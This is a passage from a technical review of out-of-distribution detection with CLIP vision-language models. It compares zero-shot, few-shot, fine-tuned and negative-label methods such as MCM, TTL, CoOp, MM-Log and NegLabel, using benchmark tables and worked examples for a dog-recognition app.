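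For zero-shot CLIP, the results depended on whether the score used a softmax. The largest cosine with a text prototype, without a softmax, failed 15 of the 17 tests on CLIP-B and 14 on CLIP-L. MCM, which applies a softmax to the cosines, failed one test on CLIP-B and none on CLIP-L. Only MCM did well on these tests, although the main text of the paper describes the zero-shot methods as doing well.

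The likely reason is the same as for the Textures results in the temperature section. A blank picture probably matches nearly all the class names about equally, and MCM removes this general match. A dog app that uses the raw cosine should therefore check for blank pictures separately. The developer could also test MCM, although its results with only dog labels might differ from those with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

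### Why the two papers disagree

Ming and colleagues found zero-shot detection about as good as trained detectors, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found it much worse. One reason for the difference is that NINCO's classes are harder. With CLIP-B/16, MCM's FPR95 was 42.74% on the usual four sets and 79.8% on NINCO. Contamination can't explain this increase, because removing ID objects from a test set should lower the FPR95 of a detector that recognises them. The tests on hard classes by Liang, Hou and colleagues and by Galil and colleagues, described in earlier sections, also suggest that class difficulty matters.

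Class-mean detectors also do worse on these classes. The class-mean cosine had an FPR95 of 38.9% on the usual four sets in the 2023 CTM tests, and 63.0% on NINCO. Both results used a ResNet-50, but the two networks were trained differently, so the 24-point increase is only a rough guide. MCM's FPR95 rose by 37 points, which suggests that hard classes hurt text prototypes more than class means.

Contamination matters more for the ranking of the methods. The usual benchmark penalises detectors for recognising ImageNet objects in the background, which a classifier trained on ImageNet is likely to do well. NINCO removes this penalty. This explanation fits the iNaturalist results above, where the trained detectors were already well ahead of MCM.

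The remaining difference is in the baselines. Ming and colleagues stress the comparison with MSP, where the two papers largely agree. On NINCO, MCM with CLIP-L has a mean FPR95 of 67.1%, which is lower than that of MSP on nine of the twelve classifiers trained only on ImageNet. But it looks uncompetitive next to classifiers with extra pretraining and better scores. The energy rows in the table by Ming and colleagues show the same pattern. In both papers, zero-shot MCM is about as good as a basic trained detector but worse than a well-chosen score on a trained classifier.

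### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods perform much better than these baselines. Ye and colleagues compared 18 detectors that all start from CLIP-B/16, so differences between networks don't complicate the comparison as they do in the NINCO results. The table shows a selection of their results.

CSP adds a large set of words for things outside the label set. FA trains prompts on labelled ID pictures. OODD stores embeddings of test pictures as they arrive, and AdaNeg combines stored test pictures with extra words. Ye and colleagues introduce TTL (test-time textual learning). The ImageNet-1k results are averages over the usual four OOD sets, and the CIFAR-100 results are averages over six.

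| Method | Uses besides class names | ImageNet-1k FPR95 | ImageNet-1k AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | nothing | 42.77 | 90.76 | 73.09 | 81.40 |
| CSP | extra words | 17.51 | 95.76 | 71.01 | 82.68 |
| FA | labelled ID pictures | 25.75 | 93.78 | 36.11 | 92.43 |
| OODD | test pictures | 23.64 | 94.09 | 74.24 | 80.55 |
| AdaNeg | extra words and test pictures | 19.22 | 96.17 | 40.52 | 88.97 |
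| TTL | test pictures | 12.46 | 97.29 | 2.36 | 99.26 |

Good results on ImageNet-1k no longer require labelled pictures. CSP uses none, and its FPR95 is half that of the energy score on a linear probe of the same encoder (35.92% in the earlier table). It also beats FA. On CIFAR-100, however, FA's FPR95 is about half that of CSP, which hardly improves on MCM. Ye and colleagues say that the extra words in CSP and AdaNeg were tailored to ImageNet, which could explain the difference. The small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-100 may also be hard to match with words, which would give an advantage to prompts trained on such pictures.

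TTL learns new text prototypes for OOD pictures while the system is in use:

1. It gives each ID class an additional prompt, which starts out as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Only the part before the class name can change.
2. For each batch of 64 test pictures, MCM computes a score, and the adaptive threshold described above divides the batch into provisional ID and OOD pictures.
3. Training adjusts the additional prompts so that they match the provisional OOD pictures better and the provisional ID pictures worse. A second loss term reduces the influence of doubtful OOD pictures, which may really be ID.
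4. The method stores up to 2,048 of the resulting text embeddings and keeps those least similar to the ID prototypes.
5. The final score is the MCM score minus a small constant times the largest cosine between the picture and a stored embedding.

Each part of the method lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1k. Learning the prompts reduced it from 42.77% to 30.56%, adding the store of embeddings reduced it to 18.40%, and adding the second loss term reduced it to 12.46%. The extra computation raised the time per image from 8.18 to 11.40 milliseconds. When learning stopped after 1,280 images, the time fell to 8.36 milliseconds and FPR95 rose only to 14.21%.

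These results measure something different from the zero-shot ones, because TTL uses many unlabelled pictures from the same OOD set it is tested on, whereas MCM and CSP must handle any OOD input without such pictures. TTL's advantage is realistic if a system repeatedly receives the same kind of unfamiliar picture, as when a camera trap regularly photographs a species missing from its list, but it would help less with a single odd picture.

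The contamination of Places also makes the ImageNet-1k figures hard to interpret. TTL accepts only 15.86% of the Places pictures, although about 59.5% contain an ImageNet object, so it must reject at least 73% of the pictures with such objects. A method that learns from the test pictures could learn any difference between the two collections, such as whether a photograph shows a scene or an object. That would lower FPR95 without making the detector better at recognising new classes. A test on NINCO would help show whether this happened, but the nine OOD datasets that Ye and colleagues used don't include it.

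Labelled pictures can still improve test-time learning. When Ye and colleagues replaced MCM with FA as the starting detector for TTL, FPR95 on ImageNet-1k fell from 12.46% to 5.88%. Training FA required labelled pictures and took about two hours on one graphics card.

A trained classifier also needs a score, and the best one varies from network to network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict good scores for a network from its degree of neural collapse, without using any OOD pictures. They trained their predictor on VGG-13 networks, then used it to shortlist about eight of 22 scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was smaller than the gap for CTM, the strongest fixed choice, by 55% on near-OOD pictures and 80% on far-OOD pictures. But a shortlist has several chances to include a good score, and the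 user still has to pick one of the eight. On 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

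## Combining image and text prototypes, and fine-tuning

A developer who has a few labelled pictures of each class can have the detector compare each new picture with both those pictures and the class names, or can use the labelled pictures to improve the prompts or the encoders. Most work of this kind starts from CLIP and uses up to 16 labelled pictures per class, a setting known as few-shot.

### Adding image similarities to text similarities

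Tip-Adapter, which appeared in 2022 as a classifier, needs no training. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested it as a detector. It works as follows:

1. Store the embedding $z_{k,d}$ of each of the $D$ labelled pictures of class $k$.
2. For a new picture with embedding $z$, compute the cosine with every stored picture and convert it to a closeness between 0 and 1.
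3. Average the closeness over the pictures of each class: $a_k = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} e^{-\beta(1 - \cos(z_{k,d},\, z))}$.
4. Add the similarity to the class name: $S_k = \alpha\, a_k + \cos(t_k, z)$.

The method predicts the class with the largest total, and that total can also serve as the detection score. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the images relative to the class name, and $\beta$ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance.

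With a large enough $\beta$, the nearest stored pictures count most, which helps with classes that form several clusters. In the example from the class-means section, half the beagles had the embedding (1, 0), half had (0, 1), and an OOD picture at (1, 1) was closer to the class mean than any beagle. With $\beta = 5$, a beagle has an average closeness of 0.50 and the OOD picture has 0.23. With $\beta = 1$, the OOD picture again has a higher closeness than the beagles.

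Wang, Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, combine the two kinds of prototype more simply. They average each class's image embeddings into a class mean, compute one MCM score with the class means and one with the text prototypes, and take the average:

$$S_{\text{MMP}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{\text{MCM}}(x; \text{class means}) + S_{\text{MCM}}(x; \text{text prototypes})\big).$$

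Tip-Adapter adds the two similarities for each class and then takes the largest total, while this score takes the maximum of each similarity separately, so the two maxima can come from different classes. Suppose an image of a husky has cosine similarities of 0.27 with the name "husky" and 0.67 with the husky mean, and lower values for malamutes. An image of a wolf has 0.28 and 0.60 for huskies, and 0.26 and 0.66 for malamutes. Without the softmax, the separate maxima average 0.47 for both images. Averaging within each class first gives a maximum of 0.47 for the husky but 0.46 for the wolf, because the wolf is closest to the name of one breed and the mean of the other.

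Wang and colleagues tested their score on ImageNet-100 with an unmodified CLIP-B/16 and computed the class means from all the training images. The table shows FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD set | Text prototypes | Class means | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 18.13 | 26.06 | 14.76 |
| SUN | 36.45 | 39.25 | 30.28 |
| Places | 34.52 | 40.59 | 34.04 |
| Textures | 41.22 | 18.46 | 17.66 |
| Average | 32.58 | 31.09 | 24.18 |

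The first two columns compare text prototypes with class means using the same encoder and score, a comparison missing from the previous section. On average the two are nearly equal, but text prototypes are better on plants and scenes, and class means are much better on textures. Combining them lowers the average by 8.4 points, and Textures alone accounts for 70% of that. Average AUROC improves only slightly, from 94.48% for text alone to 95.11% for the combination, and on SUN and Places it is slightly lower than for text alone. Wang and colleagues print the combination's average as 95.79%, but their results for the four sets average 95.11%.

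### The theorem behind the combination

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that adding class means helps. It states that the expected difference in score between an ID and an OOD picture is at least as large for the combined score as for text prototypes alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{MMP}}(x_{\text{ID}}) - S_{\text{MMP}}(x_{\text{OOD}})\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{MCM}}(x_{\text{ID}}) - S_{\text{MCM}}(x_{\text{OOD}})\big].$$

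The proof makes four assumptions:

- The image embeddings of each class lie symmetrically around the class mean.
- Because of the modality gap, an ID picture is closer to its class mean than to its class name.
- An ID picture is more similar to its own class than to the others, and equally dissimilar to all the others.
- An OOD picture is equally similar to every class.

Under the last assumption, every OOD picture gets the lowest possible MCM score, $1/K$, with either kind of prototype. An ID picture's score depends on its similarity to the prototype of the right class, and under the second assumption this similarity is higher for class means than for class names. The gap between ID and OOD scores is therefore larger with class means than with names. Averaging the two scores also gives a larger gap than using names alone.

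The last assumption removes the problem the theorem is meant to address. If every OOD picture scored exactly $1/K$, any ID picture that matched one class better than the others would score higher, and text prototypes alone would separate ID from OOD pictures perfectly. A picture of a wolf violates the assumption because wolves resemble some dog breeds more than others.

The step about ID pictures also has a gap. A softmax depends on the differences between similarities, and class means raise the similarity to the wrong classes as well as to the right one. Suppose a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the right name and 0.17 with each of 99 wrong ones, but 0.75 with the right class mean and 0.65 with each wrong one. Switching from names to class means then lowers its MCM score at $\tau = 1$ from 0.01137 to 0.01104, even though its similarity to the right class rises.

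The same argument also implies that class means alone should separate the pictures at least as well as the combination, but in the experiment the combination had a clearly lower FPR95. More plausibly, the combination does better because names and pictures lead to different mistakes, and averaging the scores cancels some of them.

### Comparing images with images in CLIP's space

CLIP's training loss compares images only with texts, never with other images, which is a reason to be careful with class means. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that this makes similarities between images unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. For example, if two beagle photographs each have a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a beagle", each lies about 72.5° from the text. The photographs could then be anywhere from 0° to 145° apart without changing the loss for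 matching them to this text.

To test this, Mistretta and colleagues used image retrieval, in which a model ranks a collection of pictures by similarity to a query picture. They compared two versions of the query:

1. The ordinary version uses the query's image embedding.
2. The other version starts from "a photo of" followed by an artificial word vector. It adjusts the vector until the text embedding is as close as possible to the query's image embedding, then searches with the text embedding.

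The second version contains no extra information about the picture, but using it means comparing text with images, as CLIP's training does. With CLIP-L/14, it raised mean average precision (a measure of how high the right pictures rank) from 52.0% to 55.3%, averaged over 15 datasets. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the score rose from 47.3% to 56.0%.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Mistretta and colleagues used the same converted embeddings for zero-shot classification, which changed the image–text comparison into a text–text one. Accuracy with CLIP-L/14 fell from 72.2% to 68.4%, so the conversion doesn't improve embeddings in general. The conversion also made little difference in SLIP, whose training, unlike CLIP's, compares images with images.

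Mistretta and colleagues did not test OOD detection, so any implication for class means is an inference. A new picture might lie close to a CLIP class mean because of its background or style rather than its subject. But retrieval compares single pictures, whereas a class mean averages many, which removes some of this variation. In Herzog and Wang's test on dogs and cats, described earlier, 16 labelled examples of each worked far better than one, which is consistent with this. Class means also remain useful in CLIP's space, as the ImageNet-100 table shows. For the dog app, where all the classes look alike, it is safer to add class means to the text prototypes than to replace them.

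### Learning the prompt

The labelled images can also improve the text prototypes. CoOp keeps both CLIP encoders frozen and replaces the words before the class name with a few trainable vectors, which all classes share. Ming and Li used four vectors in their tests, starting from the word embeddings of "a photo of a". Training adjusts the vectors to minimise cross-entropy on the labelled images.

CoCoOp extends CoOp with a small network that computes a vector from each image and adds it to all four learned context vectors in the prompt. The prototypes therefore differ between images, and the text encoder has to process every class name again for each image, whereas CoOp computes its prototypes once.

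Ming and Li tested these methods on CLIP-B/16 with 16 images per class. Tip-Adapter-F is a version of Tip-Adapter that also trains the stored image embeddings. The table gives the average FPR95 over the usual four OOD sets. The ID set is Caltech-101, which has about 100 varied object classes. MSP is the softmax score at CLIP's own temperature.

| Method | Raw maximum | MCM | MSP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
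| Zero-shot | 37.96 | 15.28 | 17.88 | 92.90 |
| Tip-Adapter | 13.86 | 6.19 | 16.15 | 95.01 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 14.78 | 6.07 | 20.05 | 95.66 |
| CoOp | 8.35 | 6.41 | 26.66 | 95.30 |
| CoCoOp | 5.94 | 5.02 | 19.13 | 95.00 |

With the raw maximum similarity as the score, CoCoOp cut FPR95 from the zero-shot detector's 37.96% to 5.94%. Switching the zero-shot detector to MCM achieves much of that improvement without any labelled images, lowering FPR95 to 15.28%. Tip-Adapter, which requires no training, is within about a point of CoCoOp when both use MCM.

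Ming and Li report that the learned prompts moved the embeddings of ID images closer to their nearest prototype and those of OOD images further away, but only by a few degrees. MSP got worse with CoOp, perhaps because CoOp minimises cross-entropy at the temperature that MSP uses and so makes the model overconfident on OOD images too.

Which score worked best depended on the label set, much as it did for zero-shot detectors.

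| ID set | Method | Raw maximum | MCM | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | Zero-shot | 1.24 | 3.03 | 14.07 |
| Food-101 | CoOp | 0.36 | 2.71 | 23.23 |
| Food-101 | CoCoOp | 0.49 | 1.91 | 12.08 |
| Oxford-Pets | Zero-shot | 0.07 | 3.02 | 28.00 |
| Oxford-Pets | CoOp | 0.11 | 0.77 | 15.64 |
| Oxford-Pets | CoCoOp | 0.08 | 0.49 | 13.71 |
| Stanford-Cars | Zero-shot | 0.07 | 0.11 | 14.60 |
| Stanford-Cars | CoOp | 0.02 | 0.05 | 17.85 |
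| Stanford-Cars | CoCoOp | 0.02 | 0.04 | 15.97 |

The raw maximum was best on food, pets and cars, where the classes are all of one kind and MCM discards what they share. MCM was best on the more varied Caltech-101. On pets and cars, the raw maximum was already almost perfect without training, so learned prompts could hardly improve on it. These two sets also don't test cases like the wolf, since none of the OOD pictures are meant to resemble the ID classes.

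With CoOp on ImageNet-1k, MCM had an FPR95 of 37.74%, beating the raw maximum by 7.44 points. This was only 5 points below zero-shot MCM and about the same as zero-shot MCM with the larger CLIP-L/14. Which scoring method did better also depended on the network. With CoOp on Caltech-101, the raw maximum did slightly better than MCM on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP (12.65% against 14.67%), but MCM did far better on a ResNet-101 version (8.54% against 26.93%).

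Text is especially useful when labelled pictures are few. When trained on 16 pictures per class of Caltech-101, CoCoOp with MCM had an FPR95 of 5.02%, while a linear probe trained on the same pictures had 14.04% with MSP and 21.37% with energy. Ming and Li attribute the difference to overfitting.

### Aligning images and texts during training

With a larger training set, a developer can fine-tune both encoders. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, did this on all of ImageNet-1k. They changed CLIP's loss so that ID pictures and ID texts move closer together. If $s_y$ is the cosine of an image with its own text, and $s_j$ runs over all the texts in the batch, the new loss for the image is

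$$L = -\frac{s_y}{\tau} + (1-\lambda)\log\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary loss. Kim and Hwang tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 and used the same change in the text direction. Its effect is visible in the derivative with respect to $s_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the right text:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = -\frac{(1 - p_y) + \lambda p_y}{\tau}.$$

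Under the ordinary loss, the pull between an image and its text disappears once $p_y$ reaches 1, which can happen at a cosine of only 0.3. With the new loss, a pull proportional to $\lambda$ remains and keeps raising the cosine.

Whether alignment training helped depended on the score. With MCM, it gave an average FPR95 of 39.18% over the usual four OOD sets, slightly worse than the 38.44% from fine-tuning with the ordinary loss. With a score that also compares the image with words for things outside the label set, which the next section covers, alignment training lowered FPR95 from 26.39% to 19.93%.

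Kim and Hwang explain that alignment brings ID pictures closer to ID names than to the outside words. MCM doesn't show this benefit, probably because its formula subtracts a picture's average similarity to the ID names, and the extra term raises that average for ID pictures. The raw maximum similarity doesn't subtract this average, but Kim and Hwang did not report that score.

### Matching class names to parts of a picture

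CLIP's image encoder also produces an embedding for each small square, or patch, of the picture. Chen, Fang and Xue (2026), in *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching*, use these patches to run the comparison in both directions. With $s_{h,k}$ for the cosine between patch $h$ and the prototype of class $k$, they compute

$$p_{h,k} = \frac{e^{s_{h,k}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{h,j}}}, \qquad q_{h,k} = \frac{e^{s_{h,k}}}{\sum_g e^{s_{g,k}}}.$$

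The first softmax, over class names, measures whether a patch matches one name better than the others. The second, over patches, measures whether a name matches one patch better than the rest. Symmetric MCM is the sum of three terms: the ordinary MCM score, the average of the 50 largest values of $p$, and the average of the 50 largest values of $q$, rescaled to a similar size.

The third term depends mainly on how far a patch's cosine with a class name exceeds the average over all patches for that name, by the same approximation as for MCM at $\tau = 1$. If half the patches in a photograph have a cosine of 0.30 with "beagle" and half have 0.15, the best patches are 0.075 above the average. In a uniform wood-grain texture, all patches match a name about equally, so the difference is close to zero. It would also be close to zero for a close-up in which the beagle fills the frame, so the term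 could lower the score of such pictures, and the other two terms would have to compensate.

The method also trains the prompts for patches. For each labelled image, the 50 patches most similar to the class name are positive examples, and the next 50 are treated as examples from outside the label set. The method uses the second group to train 300 negative prompts, whose similarities enlarge the denominator of $p$. These patches are still fairly similar to the class, so they are harder examples than random background.

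The third term contributes substantially to the result. On the same trained model, with ImageNet-1k as ID and 16 images per class, the full score had an FPR95 of 21.4%, while a similar score without the third term had 25.1%. Removing the negative prompts from the full score changed its result by less than a point.

Chen and colleagues also split ImageNet-1k into its first 500 classes, mostly natural, and its last 500, mostly man-made objects. Zero-shot MCM had an FPR95 of 14.70% on the first half and 49.18% on the second. Their method lowered these to 5.44% and 26.30%. They attribute the gap between the halves to the man-made classes having more similar text prototypes.

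### Checking the adapted model against the original

Fine-tuning on a few pictures can make a model overconfident about OOD pictures that share some superficial feature with the ID classes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, therefore keep the original CLIP embeddings alongside the adapted ones. Let $z_0$ and $t_0$ be the original embeddings of the picture and the class prompt, and $z_a$ and $t_a$ the adapted ones. Their method, MM-Log, adds the four possible cosines for each class:

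$$S = (z_0 + z_a)\cdot(t_0 + t_a) = z_0\cdot t_0 + z_0\cdot t_a + z_a\cdot t_0 + z_a\cdot t_a.$$

Training applies cross-entropy to the sums, and detection uses their energy score over all classes. An OOD image that matches a class only in the adapted model gets a high value from the last term but should get lower values from the others.

Tamang and colleagues prove two bounds on the score $S$. If adaptation has rotated either the image embedding or the text embedding by an angle $\delta$, then $S \le 4\cos(\delta/2)$. If all four image–text pairs lie within an angle $\epsilon$ of each other, then $S \ge 4\cos\epsilon$. An image that meets the first condition therefore always scores below one that meets the second when $\delta > 2\epsilon$.

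That guarantee hardly ever applies in CLIP. One of the four pairs is the original embeddings, which training can't change, and their cosine for a matching picture is about 0.3. So $\epsilon$ is at least about 72°, and $\delta$ would have to exceed 145°, which would require adaptation to nearly reverse an embedding. Tamang and colleagues describe the bound as establishing sensitivity rather than detection.

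With ImageNet-1k as ID and the usual four OOD sets, FPR95 was 42.63% for the original cosine alone, 45.88% for the adapted cosine alone, and 46.61% for their sum. Adding $z_0\cdot t_a$ to the adapted cosine lowered FPR95 to 21.37%, while adding $z_a\cdot t_0$ lowered it only to 41.77%. Using all four terms gave 18.53%. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing the original image embedding with the learned prompt.

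### Gaussian processes

The methods above compute a similarity for each class but don't measure how certain it is. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) adds this measure using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new point from its closeness to known points and gives the variance of the prediction. Each class gets one Gaussian process for its labelled images and another for its prompts. The target value is 1 at every known point, and CLIP stays frozen.

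For the pictures of a class, let $A$ be the matrix of closeness values between the stored pictures, $a$ the vector of closeness values between the new picture and each stored one, and $v$ a fitted constant. The prediction and its variance are

$$\mu = a^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad \sigma^2 = v\,(1 - a^\top A^{-1} a).$$

Far from all the stored pictures, $\mu$ falls to 0 and $\sigma^2$ rises to $v$. The closeness function is the same as Tip-Adapter's, because for embeddings of length one

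$$e^{-\|z - z'\|^2/(2\theta^2)} = e^{-(1 - \cos(z, z'))/\theta^2},$$

so that $\beta = 1/\theta^2$. The main differences are the variance and the matrix $A^{-1}$, which corrects for duplicates. If three of four stored pictures are nearly identical, Tip-Adapter's average gives them three quarters of the weight, whereas here they count as roughly one picture.

GP-Adapter then combines the two predictions for each class, with a weight of 0.15 for pictures and 0.85 for prompts, and applies a softmax. It multiplies the largest softmax value by

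$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\max} - \sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\max} + \sigma^2_{\min}},$$

where the maximum and minimum are over classes. An ID picture should be close to the examples of one class and far from the others. If its variances range from 0.2 to 1.0, the factor is 1.67. An OOD picture should be far from all of them, and a range from 0.9 to 1.0 gives a factor of 1.05. With many classes the softmax values stay close to $1/K$, as MCM's do at $\tau = 1$, so this factor could easily outweigh them. Saito and colleagues report that adding GP-Adapter to learned prompts consistently improved detection.

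### Results on ImageNet-1k

The table compares these methods when ImageNet-1k is the in-distribution (ID) dataset. All the methods start from CLIP-B/16. The first six rows come from Kim and Hwang, and the others come from the papers that introduced the methods. NINCO is the hand-checked set from the previous section.

| Method | ID pictures per class | FPR95, usual four sets | AUROC, usual four sets | FPR95, NINCO |
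|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | none | 43.63 | 90.63 | 79.23 |
| CoOp, MCM | 16 | 36.59 | 91.84 | 77.24 |
| Fine-tuned image classifier, energy | all | 49.74 | 87.18 | 55.47 |
| Both encoders fine-tuned, MCM | all | 38.44 | 90.36 | 61.88 |
| Alignment training, MCM | all | 39.18 | 91.43 | 65.64 |
| Alignment training, outside words | all | 19.93 | 95.13 | 49.70 |
| SUPREME | 16 | 20.70 | 95.38 | – |
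| Symmetric MCM | 16 | 21.37 | 95.27 | – |
| MM-Log | few | 18.53 | 95.72 | 59.38 |

SUPREME, the full method of Wang and colleagues, adds learned prompts and trained mappings between image and text embeddings to the combined score. Scoring the same trained model with text prototypes alone gave an FPR95 of 26.02%, so the training accounts for more of the improvement than the added comparisons do. Computing the class means from all the training images, instead of 16 per class, lowered FPR95 only from 20.70% to 20.28%.

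The four best results on the usual sets are too close to rank, because MM-Log's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the four. Tamang and colleagues list alignment training at 39.33%, close to its result with MCM. With outside words, alignment training is within 1.5 points of MM-Log on the usual sets and nearly 10 points better on NINCO.

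The simpler methods also compare differently on NINCO, where CoOp improves on zero-shot MCM by only 2 points. An ordinary classifier, made by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder without any text, has the worst FPR95 in the table on the usual sets but the second-best on NINCO. Learning a prompt from 16 pictures per breed would therefore probably do little to help the dog app reject wolves. A developer with thousands of labelled dog pictures should also test an ordinary image classifier with the energy score.

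## Adding words for things outside the label set

MCM compares a picture only with the names of the known classes. The developer of the dog app can also add other texts, such as "wolf" or "sofa", to the softmax alongside the breeds.

### The share of probability on known classes

Let $s_1, \dots, s_K$ be the cosines of a picture with the $K$ class names, and $r_1, \dots, r_M$ its cosines with $M$ added texts. The usual score is

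$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The detection score is the share of the softmax probability that falls on known classes. Without added texts, the score is 1 for every picture, so detection depends entirely on the added texts.

Suppose the developer adds two texts to the five breeds: "wolf", which helps, and "sled dog", which overlaps with "husky". The table uses the three pictures from the MCM example and the sofa, which had a cosine of 0.19 with "husky" and 0.10 with the other breeds. The temperature is 0.01.

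| Picture | Cosine with "wolf" | Cosine with "sled dog" | Score, "wolf" added | Score, "sled dog" added | Score, both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.993 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Husky or malamute | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Wolf | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Sofa | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.992 |

Adding "wolf" lowers the wolf's score to 0.06 and hardly affects the dogs. Adding only "sled dog" takes most of the clear husky's probability, and the wolf then outscores both dogs. The sofa scores at least 0.99 in every case because neither added text fits it. The softmax only compares texts with each other, so the sofa can score high even though it matches "husky" poorly. A good list of added texts therefore needs something that fits each kind of OOD picture and nothing that fits the known classes.

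### Names supplied by the user

The simplest source of extra words is a user who knows what other classes might appear. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed this for cases where a developer can name the likely OOD classes but has no images of them. They tested it on CLIP-B/32, adding the true names of the OOD test classes. For house numbers, they added only the word "number".

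| ID set | OOD set | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, OOD names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 96.90 | 99.95 |

The first two results with added names are identical because swapping the ID and OOD sets changes the score from $S$ to $1 - S$ and also reverses which pictures should score higher, so AUROC stays the same. With both lists of names, the detector is an ordinary two-way classifier. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it came close to the 96.23% that Fort and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and measuring Mahalanobis distance.

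In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet-1k, giving it the true class names of the usual four OOD sets. FPR95 was 14.69%, compared with 43.93% for MCM. (At $\tau = 1$ it was 64.20%.) They describe this as an oracle, since a real user wouldn't have those names.

The contamination of Places distorts even this result. The oracle accepted only 25.32% of the Places pictures, so it must have rejected many that contain ImageNet objects. For example, adding the name "hayfield" can lower the probability of the ImageNet class "hay" for a photograph of a hayfield.

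### Words generated from the pictures

ZOC (Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2022) uses a captioning model trained on COCO to generate words for each test picture, so the user doesn't have to supply names. The method drops words that are already ID names and adds the rest to the softmax.

COCO covers far fewer kinds of object than ImageNet, so Jiang and colleagues built an updated version for ImageNet-1k. They used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe every picture. They collected the objects it mentioned and used ChatGPT to remove words similar to ImageNet class names. The updated version's FPR95 was 85.19%, about twice that of MCM.

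They attribute much of this to ID pictures. LLaVA may call an Alaskan malamute a "dog", which isn't an ImageNet-1k class name but fits the picture very well. If the filter misses that word, the word does the same damage as "sled dog" above. A word generated from a picture will usually fit that picture, whether it is ID or OOD, so the method depends on the filter to remove such words for ID pictures. The result is weaker evidence about the original ZOC, because a competing team rebuilt the method with different models and a different filter.

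EOE, a later method, uses a large language model to suggest OOD classes that might look like the known ones, so it doesn't need to caption the test images. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, list its FPR95 as 30.09% on the same benchmark.

### Neutral prompts

The added texts don't have to name anything. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds vague sentences such as "a large photo of the scene we live in". In its method, CMA, the designer writes as many of these neutral prompts as there are classes, with no automatic selection rule. The score's numerator contains only the best-matching class name, as in MCM, and the temperature is 1.

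Lee and colleagues argue that a neutral sentence takes little from a picture that clearly matches a class name but much more from one that doesn't. The high-temperature approximation from the MCM section gives a more exact account. If $\bar s$ is a picture's mean cosine with the class names and $\bar r$ its mean cosine with an equal number of neutral prompts, CMA ranks pictures by approximately

$$s_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s + \bar r).$$

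MCM subtracts only $\bar s$. CMA replaces half of this with $\bar r$, which measures how well the picture matches text that names no class. With $k$ neutral prompts per class name, the weight on $\bar r$ is $k/(1+k)$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Performance in the experiments followed the same pattern, with most of the improvement below $k = 0.5$ and the best result at $k = 1$.

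On ImageNet-1k, CMA had an FPR95 of 32.79%, compared with 42.82% for MCM. CMA also uses bare class names without a template, so the comparison changes two things. The wording of the neutral prompts mattered even more than the choice of method, with a difference of 19.95 points in average FPR95 between the best and worst prompts. If the main result comes from the best prompt, the worst would have had an FPR95 of about 53%, worse than MCM's. The prompt about "the scene we live in" did best on SUN's scene images but poorly on average. Lee and colleagues suggest tailoring the prompts to the setting, which again requires some idea of which OOD inputs will appear.

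### Large lists of distant words

NegLabel, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced, takes its words from a dictionary and chooses them without any pictures:

1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words.
2. Embed each candidate and each class name with the template "The nice {label}."
3. Compute the cosine of each candidate with every class name, and record the value that only 5% of the class names exceed.
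4. Keep the 10,000 candidates for which this value is lowest.
5. Split these words into 100 groups, compute the score $S$ with each group at $\tau = 0.01$, and average the results.

With 1,000 classes, step 3 records roughly a candidate's 50th-highest cosine, so a word can be very close to a few class names and still pass. Jiang and colleagues chose this value to keep a few unusual class names from distorting the selection. Using the single closest name raised FPR95 from 25.40% to 26.81%.

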